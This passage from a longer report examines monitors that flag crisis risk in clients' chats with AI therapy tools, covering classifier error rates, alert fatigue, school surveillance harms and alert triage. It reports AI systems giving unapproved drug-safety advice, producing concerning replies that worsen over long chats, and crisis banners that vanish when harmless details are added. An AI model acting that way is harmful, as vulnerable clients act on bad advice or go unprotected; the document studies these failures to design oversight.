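### What each kind of monitor misses

A word filter misses phrases its designers did not think of. Swaminathan and colleagues describe four crisis messages that the filter missed, which included the phrases "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The team could add those phrases to the list, but clients can always express the same thing in other words.

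Trained classifiers learn from examples and can take context into account. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) compared two of them on whole conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the western United States. A model based on word frequencies caught 40 percent of the conversations that counselors had rated as higher risk. A neural network that represents words in context caught 62 percent, but its false positive rate was 7 percent, compared with 2 percent for the word-frequency model.

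Four people then reread the conversations where the neural network had disagreed with the counselors' ratings. They sided with the network in 15 of the 32 conversations it had been marked as missing, and in 13 of the 33 it had been marked as flagging in error. The counselors sometimes handle several chats at a time. Errors in human ratings make any sensitivity figure based on them less reliable.

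Off-the-shelf moderation models are a poor substitute for a purpose-built monitor. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that the health company Verily had instructed to look for eight kinds of crisis. Verily's model caught 99 percent of 900 simulated crisis messages. OpenAI's general moderation model caught 42 percent and NVIDIA's caught 76 percent, partly because neither covers all eight kinds.

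The Verily model's specificity was similarly high, at 99.2 percent, but the harmless messages in that test were about topics such as insurance, lab results and finding a doctor. On a second set of messages, about mental health, specificity fell to 85.9 percent. If 2 percent of messages were crises, the PPV would be about 72 percent at the first specificity and 12 percent at the second. The study tested only single messages, so it doesn't show how well the model would work in the middle of a conversation.

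Farinhas and colleagues at the digital health company Sword Health used more realistic material. Ten psychologists played clients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others rated 1,134 of their messages. At a setting that caught 95 percent of the risky messages, the larger MindGuard classifier wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the safe ones. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B, flagged 8.8 percent. Only about 42 messages were risky, so the 95 percent catch rate is a rough estimate.

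A false positive rate of 5.4 percent per message can still be too high for a therapist. If a monitor wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of $n$ messages produces at least one false alert with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.054 and ten messages from the client, this comes to 43 percent. The therapist with 90 conversations a week would get false alerts on almost 40 of them. In practice the number would be lower, because the mistakes would cluster in the same conversations. For example, a client who says she is drowning in work may say it several times. The number would probably still be too high for anyone to want alerts straight from such a classifier.

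One solution is to have a language model check whatever the classifier flags. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built such a check to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events. In their supplement, they report that on a public set of single messages, the check cut false positives from 10 percent of safe messages to 1.6 percent, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8 to 87.7 percent. The check can't recover anything the classifier misses, so the classifier has to be oversensitive.

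The full system did less well on 662 simulated conversations, three quarters of which were risky. It caught 92 percent of the risky ones but flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. In a practice where 1 percent of conversations are risky, only about 6 percent of its alerts would be correct.

Ash's live monitor has the same two-part design, with a fast model that flags messages and a slower language model that verifies them. The monitor runs in parallel with the AI that talks to the user and has no access to that AI's replies. In the audit of 20,000 conversations, the language model that judged whole conversations afterwards flagged 800. The live monitor had detected 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of the other 344. If all 456 were genuine, the live monitor caught 85 percent of the genuine cases among the 800, and if some were not, it caught a smaller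 share.

In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the AI had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury. Stamatis and colleagues reasonably count the 77 as successes because Ash's task is to get help to the user, but all 80 would be misses for a therapist who relies on an alert.

Monitors that read only the client's side cannot catch errors by the AI. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, had a separate language model read both sides of 100 conversations that clinicians had written for the test. The model found every conversation in which the user hinted at self-harm, however subtly, but only 74 percent of those in which the AI responded badly to such a hint. It found 68 percent of those in which the AI was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. Judging whether a reply is good enough seems harder than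 noticing that a client is in danger.

| Monitor | What it judges | Harmless material in the test | Concerning items caught | False alerts per 1,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Message Detector 1 (Swaminathan and colleagues) | One message | Real messages to a care team | 93–97% | 3 |
| Verily's filter (Nelson and colleagues) | One message | Simulated messages about health care | 99% | 8 |
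| Verily's filter, second test | One message | Messages on mental health topics | 98% | 141 |
| MindGuard (Farinhas and colleagues) | One message, with earlier ones as context | Psychologists playing clients | 95% | 54 |
| Classifier with language-model check (Areias and colleagues) | Whole conversation | Simulated therapy chats | 92% | 150 |
| Language model in the Ash audit (Stamatis and colleagues) | Whole conversation | Real chats with Ash | 6 of 6 | 8 |

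The oldest and simplest system has the fewest false alerts, but this is due more to the messages it received than to its design. The Ash result is the most relevant to a therapist because it comes from real conversations with an AI about mental health, but it is based on six cases.

Large language models are slower and more expensive to run than small classifiers, and Farinhas and colleagues consider them impractical for real-time use. SonderMind nevertheless runs its safety checks as separate calls to a language model, and AI Engineer (2026) reports that this separation makes them harder to defeat through manipulation or gradual drift in the conversation. Speed is much less of an obstacle for asynchronous review, because only the response to a client in immediate danger has to come within seconds. A large model can spend a minute on each of the therapist's 90 conversations and still finish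 long before she opens the first one.

### ChatGPT Health's crisis banner

A monitor can catch most crises in a test and still react to the wrong things. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026. When the tool detects a possible crisis, it shows a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The tool doesn't alert a professional, but it has to make the same decision as a monitor that would.

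The team wrote 14 short cases of people with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 cases, and never in the 160 attempts for the other ten.

One of the patients was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message described only his symptoms and history, the banner appeared all 16 times. When the team added normal results from routine blood tests, it appeared in none of 16, though blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is about to take an overdose. In both cases, ChatGPT Health's written advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians who set the standard had accepted as reasonable.

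The banner also appeared less reliably in some of the more serious cases. It appeared in only one of the six cases in which the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, compared with three of the other eight. With so few cases, this difference could be chance. The blood test finding could not be chance, and it is more useful to someone choosing a monitor because it suggests a simple test. The practice can add ordinary details, such as a lab result, a joke or a question about dinner, to messages that should raise an alert and see whether the alert still appears.

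Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool at a single point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since. The researchers note that updates could alter the tool's behavior, which is a reason to repeat such tests after every update.

### Signs that add up over time

Some danger becomes visible only late in a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, showing them a growing share of each. The models could recognize harmless chats from the first 30 percent, but they mostly failed to recognize suicide attempts, the most serious category, until they had seen most of the conversation. A monitor has to keep scoring until the conversation ends, because it would miss many of these cases if it cleared conversations based on their opening.

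An alert doesn't need to identify the exact message that first shows risk, because a difference of two turns matters little to a therapist who reads the conversation the next morning. Clinicians don't always agree on that message either. In the study by Areias and colleagues, five psychologists usually picked the same one, but when they disagreed, they were about two turns apart on average.

The AI's behavior can also deteriorate gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that concerning replies became more common as simulated conversations went on, especially when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some conversations worsened slowly, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. A monitor that keeps only its latest score will clear a conversation that recovered, even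 though the client has already read the concerning replies. Keeping the highest score as well would avoid this.

A monitor might also count repeated warning signs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied automated detectors to 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval transcripts. Signs of risk tended to recur from one reply to the next and to appear together in the same reply. The study treats one detection as weak evidence of psychological harm and a run of them as a pattern worth watching. That seems sensible as long as repeated detections aren't counted as independent evidence, since a detector that misreads a client's sarcasm once will probably misread it again in the next reply.

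None of this helps with the client who withdrew over several weeks, starting with bad sleep and a skipped choir practice. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that MindGuard doesn't follow risk across sessions and may miss gradual patterns. Catching these patterns takes more than assessing each conversation accurately.

Suppose a client's depression scores over four sessions should be 14, 12, 9 and 7. A monitor that estimates 11, 11, 10 and 10 is off by only two points on average but shows almost no improvement. A monitor that estimates 17, 15, 12 and 10 is off by three points every time but captures the full improvement. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a set of tests for tracking depression across counseling sessions, reports a similar case. One method scored individual sessions slightly more accurately than another, but its error in estimating change was more than four times as large, and it missed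 that the client had improved past the cutoff for depression. A therapist who wants to know whether a client is withdrawing should therefore ask the vendor how accurately the monitor measures change, because accuracy on single sessions doesn't establish that.

The monitor also needs some record of what the client said before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests where risk spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how often the responses were still unsafe.

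The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence, so they would leave out choir practice. A therapist's monitor would need broader notes, perhaps a line after each conversation on sleep, activities and contact with other people, which a language model could compare every week or two. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Mistakes would stay in the notes, so a false one from March could distort every alert in April.

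Old notes can mislead even when they are accurate. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses simulations based on the chat histories of 22 people to test whether an AI with memory adjusts as a user recovers from a crisis or lags behind. A monitor could lag too, and keep raising alerts in June about something a client said in March and has since worked through with her therapist.

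## Why too many alerts go unanswered

A therapist who still gets alerts in June about something her client said in March will probably open them later or stop opening them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that alarm fatigue has two possible explanations, and that the remedy depends on which is right.

Alerts may go unanswered because of desensitization, overload, or both. Desensitization means people respond less to an alert the longer they have lived with it. If that is the cause, a new kind of alert should get its best response in the first weeks and then lose it, even if the number of alerts stays the same. Overload means people have more alerts in front of them than they have time or attention to sort. If that is the cause, response should fall as the number of alerts at one moment rises, especially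 when many are uninformative repeats. A practice with desensitized staff could retire old alerts or change how they look, but changing the look won't help overloaded staff, who need fewer alerts.

### Nurses and bedside alarms

Much of the research comes from hospitals, where monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in patients' rooms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly showed the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. Only 1 percent of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable on the general ward, compared with 13 percent in intensive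 care.

The team then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared this response time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the preceding 120 minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in the preceding 120 minutes | Ward, modeled response | Ward, time to answer half | Ward, time to answer 90% | Intensive care, modeled response | Intensive care, time to answer half |
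|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 2.8 min | 1.6 min |
| 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 5.3 min | 6.3 min |
| 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 8.5 min | 16.0 min |

The modeled response times double on the ward and triple in intensive care, but the raw ward figures are less consistent. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses reached half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. The slowest responses got slower, with one alarm in ten going unanswered for more than an hour. The difference between the middle and top groups could also be due to chance, since the top group had only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care.

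It also isn't clear that the alarms caused the delays, because the sample was too small for the team to adjust for workload. A nurse busy with one sick child will be slow to reach another, and a loose sensor in the second child's room will keep sounding in the meantime. That would produce the same association between alarms and delays without any fatigue.

Bonafide's group then ran a larger study, with 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

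Nurses responded to bedside alarms in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the same patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, compared with 10.7 minutes otherwise. They took 11.7 minutes when family members were in the room and 6.3 minutes when they were not. For alarms that signaled a lethal heart rhythm, they took 1.2 minutes. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average.

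So these nurses still heard the alarms. Bonafide and colleagues think they used rules of thumb to judge how likely each alarm was to be life-threatening. Observers at another children's hospital asked nine nurses to think aloud and recorded similar reasoning. Nurses who decided not to go to a room said that the alarm had been brief, that a parent was there, or that they had just checked the child.

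Guessing like this is sensible when one alarm in 235 is actionable, but 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often nurses guess wrong. If they badly misjudged one actionable alarm in 100, there would be a 60 percent chance of finding no such mistakes among the 50.

The 2017 result is evidence against an effect that builds up within two hours, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of exposure. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. This difference is consistent with slow desensitization, but also with beginners being more cautious.

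### Reminders on a doctor's screen

Written alerts are closer to what the therapist would receive. Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of the drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

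Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. This favors overload as the explanation, with the overload coming from the alerts rather than from a full schedule.

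Taken literally, the 30 percent figure means that extra reminders can reduce the total amount of useful work. If a clinician accepts a share $a$ of reminders when there is one per visit, then with $n$ reminders the number accepted per visit is

$$n \times a \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$$

This comes to $a$ for one reminder, $1.4a$ for two, $1.47a$ for three and $1.37a$ for four. The total falls at four because the fourth reminder reduces acceptances of the other three by more than it adds. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, so many clinicians were already near the point where another reminder lowers the total.

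The overload explanation assumes that receiving more reminders caused the lower acceptance, but the study can't establish this. It compared different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients with more urgent things to discuss. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' illnesses, but only roughly. They also found that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of their reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

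Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians. They found no decline in response over time, but six reminders are not many, and the evidence elsewhere is mixed. They cite an alert that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire faster of an alert that serves someone else's research than of one about the patient they are treating.

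### Five clinics where responses held up

Staff at five family medicine clinics attached to a university medical center in the American Midwest showed neither pattern. Their reminder system, ClinfoTracker, issued 988,149 reminders between January 2006 and July 2012. Staff acted on 60 percent and recorded discussing another 27 percent. The odds of action rose very slightly from month to month, and by about 17 percent with each additional reminder at a visit.

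The clinics had designed the system to avoid fatigue, with help from an engineer who had worked on aviation displays. A reminder appeared only when a service was due, and it named the action without explaining it. Almost everyone used a printed sheet of reminders, which they could look at whenever it suited them during the visit, and they could carry on without responding. The system checked several sources of data to avoid reminding doctors about services that patients had already received.

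Physicians discussed each new reminder at a monthly meeting before it went live. The clinics began with reminders for screening and prevention, then added a set for chronic diseases every two or three months. When a reminder about asthma plans proved unworkable, they switched it off until nurses had the time and training to follow it.

The 60 percent isn't comparable to the 19 percent in New York, because the clinics also counted it as action when staff recorded that a patient had declined or didn't qualify. To encourage responses, the clinics also gave coffee mugs and gift cards to physicians with high response rates, and later paid about $12 per half-day session to those who documented at 90 percent of visits that they had considered the reminders or problem list. There were no comparison clinics, so nobody can tell which of the rules mattered. But their results show that responses can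 hold up for more than six years under a steady stream of alerts.

For a therapist's monitor, I would copy the meeting before the mug.

 

Therapists have more reason to open an alert if they have agreed that this type of alert is worth having and can get it switched off when it isn't.

### Measuring fatigue

Researchers have rarely defined alert fatigue in a way that can be measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found only one that did, using the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Most reviews counted alerts, acceptances or overrides. Only three reported how often clinicians overrode an alert that they should have followed.

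A doctor who dismisses 95 percent of alerts may be right every time, so a high dismissal rate alone doesn't establish fatigue. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, neither the slow nurses nor the New York clinicians have clearly shown fatigue.

A single therapist would struggle to use the measure because they would get too few alerts. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in appropriate responses from 90 to 70 percent takes about 60 alerts that needed action in each of the two periods. A therapist who gets one such alert a week would need more than a year to collect the baseline alone, so a practice would have to pool its therapists' figures.

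It is also unclear how much reducing alerts helps. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) notes that fewer than 23 percent of intensive care alarms are actionable, but that nobody knows whether removing the others reduces fatigue or improves responses. Removing useless alerts is still worthwhile because it saves time.

### Alerts about pupils' accounts

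Among systems that monitor writing, the software used in schools is the closest to a therapist's monitor. It scans what pupils write on school accounts and sends worrying passages to adults who know them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025) cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers said their schools used such technology.

One product, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used public records to show that school officials had judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework triggered more than 200 of the alerts. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

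According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff look for false positives before the company reports anything to a school, so these alerts should already have passed a human check. But those staff may not know that a grim passage was written for an English assignment, while the teacher who set the assignment would recognize it at once.

Slightly more than a third of the Lawrence alerts were worth having, compared with 1 percent on the hospital ward and 66 percent for Cerebral's message detector. The remaining 800 or so were nonissues, which would have taken staff 200 hours to review at 15 minutes each. The figures don't show how quickly staff responded or whether their responses slowed, so they are evidence of a heavy load but not of fatigue.

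The worst harm in Lurye's account came from adults who acted too readily. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican wrote an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalizations followed. Some of those hospitalizations may have saved lives, but an unnecessary one can discourage a young person from seeking help.

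False alerts can harm the client more than they burden the reviewer. Cerebral's staff accepted 20 false alerts to avoid one missed crisis, which put the alert threshold at a 4.8 percent chance of a crisis. If the possible harm to clients made a false alert twice as bad, the acceptable number would fall to 10, and the threshold would rise to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

Lawrence officials said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and that they later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Lurye doesn't report whether the new settings missed any real threats. The district let its Gaggle contract end in summer 2025, and *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports that the district switched to another monitoring product. Companies rarely publish their rates of false alerts,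 so a practice should count its own false alerts from the first day.

### From the ward to the inbox

Therapists probably guess from context, as the nurses did. A therapist will open an alert sooner if the client has been in crisis before, and later if the last five alerts about that client were false alarms. She needs information to base that guess on. In the 2015 hospital study, the text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". An alert to a therapist can quote what the client wrote.

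Response times on the ward don't carry over to reviewing client conversations. A bedside monitor will usually sound again if the child gets worse, and a nurse can glance through a window or rely on a parent in the room. A client who writes one sentence at midnight and closes the app may give no further signal, and may be alone. Unread messages also accumulate, so overload seems a greater danger for reviewers than for nurses on the ward.

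The New York findings are closer to the therapist's situation, with two differences. Those clinicians saw reminders while a patient was waiting to talk about something else, so the 30 percent drop may partly reflect competition for time during the visit. A therapist who has set aside half an hour for alerts has less competing for her attention. A typical New York clinician also received about 100 reminders and drug warnings a week, while the therapist with an accurate monitor receives two alerts. If her classifier wrongly flagged 40 of her 90 conversations, her alert load would be much closer to the clinicians'.

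### Waiting for a second sign and merging repeats

One way to reduce alarms is to sound them only if the signal lasts. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) analyzed 16,212 hours of blood oxygen and pulse monitoring for 49 premature babies in a Nairobi hospital. The monitors recorded 565,413 alarms, and 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less. The team recommends delaying the alarm, and cites earlier work in which a 15-second delay removed 70 percent of alarms.

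The reduction in Nairobi might be smaller, because the listed default settings already included a 15-second delay. The team didn't check whether any of the short alarms preceded an emergency, so their data can't show what a delay would miss. They cite other work suggesting that longer delays don't compromise the detection of emergencies.

The equivalent for a conversation is to send an alert only after two flagged messages instead of one. With the MindGuard classifier, this would lower the chance of a false alert in a harmless ten-message conversation from 43 to 10 percent, if its mistakes are independent. The chance of missing a real risk depends on how often the client repeats himself. If the classifier catches 95 percent of risky messages, it will catch both of two such messages about 90 percent of the time. But a client who says only once that he means to die would raise no alert unless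 the classifier also wrongly flagged another of his messages. Waiting for a second message therefore suits signs that last, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends, and should never apply to a stated intention to die.

Merging repeated alerts loses less information. In New York, about 26 percent of reminders were repeats. If repeats really do lower acceptance as much as Ancker and colleagues found, cutting that share to 16 percent would raise acceptance from about 19 to 24 percent. To avoid counting the same alarm twice, Masabo and colleagues counted a new one only if the type of alarm changed or more than 30 seconds had passed.

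A practice could combine all alerts about the same client and concern within a week into one entry. But a third mention of suicide in five days means something different from the first, and the therapist won't see it if it is added to an entry she has already closed. The entry should show a running count and reopen when something is added, and any more serious statement should raise a separate alert.

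### Thresholds for one client, and digests

The same reading can be alarming for one patient and reassuring for another. In the Nairobi data, about 45 percent of oxygen readings were above the upper limit. A high reading is a warning for a premature baby on extra oxygen, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes, but it is a good sign for a baby breathing ordinary air. The protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who weren't on extra oxygen. Staff didn't do so consistently, and individual thresholds reduce unnecessary alerts only if someone keeps them up to date.

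Suppose one of the therapist's clients has had suicidal thoughts for years and talks about them every week in session. She learns nothing new from an alert each time he mentions them to the AI, so she might ask for alerts only when he mentions a plan, a method or a date. This makes the monitor less sensitive for the client who is most at risk, and he may get worse without mentioning any of the three. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific can produce dangerous false negatives. A threshold set for one client should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the therapist renews it, and she should still see the mentions it filters out, even if she sees them later.

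Less urgent items can go in a digest that the reviewer reads once a day or once a week. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot with two speeds of review. When its monitor detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, school staff immediately get an email and a text message. If the pupil says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours.

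Asking the pupil first spares school staff many false alarms, but a frightened pupil may say no because she doesn't want her school to know. She could then wait a day for someone to read the chat, which is too long if harm could come within hours. *Triaging Casual From Critical* proposes that software sort the messages instead, sending likely disclosures to counselors and answering exaggeration with lighter support. That avoids relying on the pupil's answer but depends on the software recognizing a joke, and the proposal has not been tested in schools.

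A digest delays the urgent alerts that are sent to it by mistake. If a monitor sends eight alerts a week to the digest and 2 percent of them are urgent, the digest will contain an urgent alert about once every six weeks. That alert will wait an average of 12 hours in a daily digest and three and a half days in a weekly one. The client's question about stopping her exposure exercises belongs in the daily digest, while the skipped choir practice can go in the weekly one.

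A digest also shows the therapist many items at once, which is when the New York clinicians accepted the fewest reminders. A sixty-line digest would overload the therapist again, so items that never lead to action should eventually be removed from the digest too.

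## Ranking alerts, routing them and staffing the queue

After a practice has removed unnecessary alerts, it still has to decide who answers each remaining one and how soon. Saturday night's message about suicide and the question about stopping exposure exercises can both be correct alerts. If both go to the therapist's inbox as unread emails, she will find them on Monday in the order they arrived.

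### Urgency and severity

Severity is how bad the harm would be, and urgency is how soon someone has to act to prevent it. The two often go together, as when a client says he is about to take an overdose. But a client who tells the AI about abuse that ended 20 years ago has raised a severe problem that can wait for her therapist. A client who plans to send her sister an angry email at lunchtime has a much smaller problem, but someone has to act before then to help.

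Urgency can also depend on facts outside the message. In *Nurses' perceptions of a digital supportive intervention for patients with breast cancer*, a nurse said that fever worried her less just before a chemotherapy session, because the patient's blood cells have usually recovered by then. A few days after a session, she might want a blood sample quickly. The nurses therefore looked up the treatment cycle before deciding how fast to act on a fever alert.

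Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, put several such considerations into one score, which ranks trainee therapists' sessions for a supervisor:

$$U = \big(0.40R + 0.35S + 0.25(1 - E)\big)(1 + V)$$

$R$ is the probability of risk, $S$ the severity of the client's symptoms and $E$ the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1. $V$ measures how sharply mood changes during the session. A score above 0.7 triggers an immediate alert to the supervisor, and one between 0.4 and 0.7 triggers a review within the current supervision cycle.

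Counting experience makes sense because a beginner is more likely to need help with the same client. But when the terms are added, low values can offset a high one. If $R$ is 0.9, $S$ is 0.4, $E$ is 0.8 and the mood is steady, the score is 0.55, and a client at very high risk waits for the next supervision meeting. The system limits this problem by sending any disclosure of suicidal thoughts or abuse straight to the supervisor. It has to recognize the disclosure first, though, and it identified risk correctly in only 14 of 22 test sessions.

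Judging urgency and severity separately is safer. Urgency can determine an alert's place in the queue, and severity can determine who handles it and how hard staff try to reach a client who doesn't answer the phone.

### Four levels

The scheme below has four levels. Its time limits follow from the rule that someone must read the message and reach the client before irreversible harm occurs. A practice with different clients might therefore need different limits.

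| Level | Trigger | First recipient | Response time | If nobody acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Client states an intention or plan to kill himself or hurt someone, has taken an overdose, or is in danger from another person now | Reviewer on duty, with a copy to the treating professional | Acknowledge within 5 minutes and try to reach the client within 15, at any hour | System phones a backup reviewer after 5 minutes and the clinical lead after 10 |
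| Urgent | AI has told a client that a particular drug is safe for her; client has new suicidal thoughts but states no plan or intention | Reviewer on duty, with a copy to the treating professional | 1 hour, at any hour | Backup reviewer after 30 minutes, clinical lead after 1 hour |
| Next working day | Client asks whether she can stop her exposure exercises | Treating professional | End of the next working day | Covering colleague takes over, and the AI tells the client that the answer is late |
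| Before the next session | Client sleeps badly and skips choir practice; AI suggests that a client distance themselves from a friend | Treating professional, in a digest | Next session or 7 days, whichever comes first | Shared team reads the item and contacts the professional |

The drug advice should have been held for approval, so an alert about it means that this safeguard failed and the client may already be acting on the advice.

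An alert is acknowledged when a named person has taken charge of it. Opening the email doesn't count, because the person who opened it may have assumed a colleague would deal with it. Receiving an alert can create legal duties, so everyone on the escalation list needs to have agreed to be on it.

Acknowledging an alert shouldn't stop its timer altogether. A reviewer may accept an alert, fail to reach the client and then get pulled into another call. For the top two alert levels, the system should keep sending reminders until the reviewer records what happened.

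### Alerts that skip the queue

Immediate alerts should go straight to a person, whatever score the monitor gives the rest of the conversation. A client who states a plan to die or describes a medical emergency, such as chest pain, needs urgent attention even if their previous 20 messages were cheerful.

A fault in the alert system also belongs here, even though no client has written anything worrying. Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) report in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* that 24 percent of the alerts in OptiLink-HF, a German trial of heart implants that detect fluid in the lungs, never reached the treating physicians. The person on duty can't tell a lost alert from a night with no alerts. A practice can send itself a test alert every hour and page someone if it doesn't arrive.

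The list of triggers has to stay short, because every alert that skips the queue delays the others and may compete with a more serious one.

### How long alerts wait

Suppose one reviewer handles all alerts. They arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short cases and a few long ones, with a mean $S$ of 10 minutes. The reviewer is busy for a share $\rho = \lambda S$ of the time. If she takes alerts in order of arrival, the mean wait before she starts on one is

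$$W = \frac{\rho S}{1 - \rho}$$

At four alerts an hour, $\rho$ is 4 × 10/60, or 0.67, and the mean wait is 20 minutes. At five, $\rho$ is 0.83 and the mean wait is 50 minutes. One more alert an hour adds half an hour to the mean wait because the reviewer has little spare time left to catch up after a busy spell. At six an hour she has none, and the queue keeps growing.

Now suppose the most urgent 10 percent go first, although the reviewer still finishes the alert she is working on. They take up a share $\rho_u = 0.1\rho$ of her time, and the mean waits are

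$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \frac{\rho S}{1 - \rho_u}, \qquad W_{\text{other}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1 - \rho_u)(1 - \rho)}$$

| Mean wait in minutes | 4 alerts an hour | 5 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts, in order of arrival | 20 | 50 |
| Urgent 10 percent, if they go first | 7 | 9 |
| Other alerts, if the urgent ones go first | 21 | 55 |
| Urgent 10 percent, if they interrupt the reviewer | 0.7 | 0.9 |
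| Other alerts, if urgent ones interrupt | 22 | 55 |

Reviewing urgent alerts first shortens their wait considerably and delays the others only slightly, but a nine-minute wait is still too long for the Immediate level. At five alerts an hour, 53 percent of urgent alerts would wait more than five minutes, mostly while the reviewer finished something less important. If she interrupted that work for urgent alerts, about 5 percent of them would wait that long, and the other alerts would wait only about a minute longer on average. A backup reviewer is needed for the remaining 5 percent.

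This protection depends on the monitor labeling alerts correctly. If it labels one urgent alert in five as ordinary, the clients in those conversations wait an average of 55 minutes, longer than they would with no ranking. Labeling more alerts urgent as a precaution also lengthens the wait for alerts with that label. At five alerts an hour, their mean wait rises from 9 to 14 minutes if half of all alerts are labeled urgent, and to 33 minutes if 90 percent are.

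The waits are just as sensitive to handling time. Ten minutes is a plausible average for reading an alert and making a short call, but *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports that reviewing one transmission from an implanted heart monitor takes 11.3 minutes. If alerts took that long on average, the mean wait at five alerts an hour would be three hours. A call with a suicidal client can easily last an hour, so a reviewer who handles several such calls will quickly fall behind.

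A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the original 50 minutes to about two. A practice should therefore plan for its busiest hour rather than its daily average. For clients who write after work, that hour may well be late in the evening.

### Did prompt response change outcomes?

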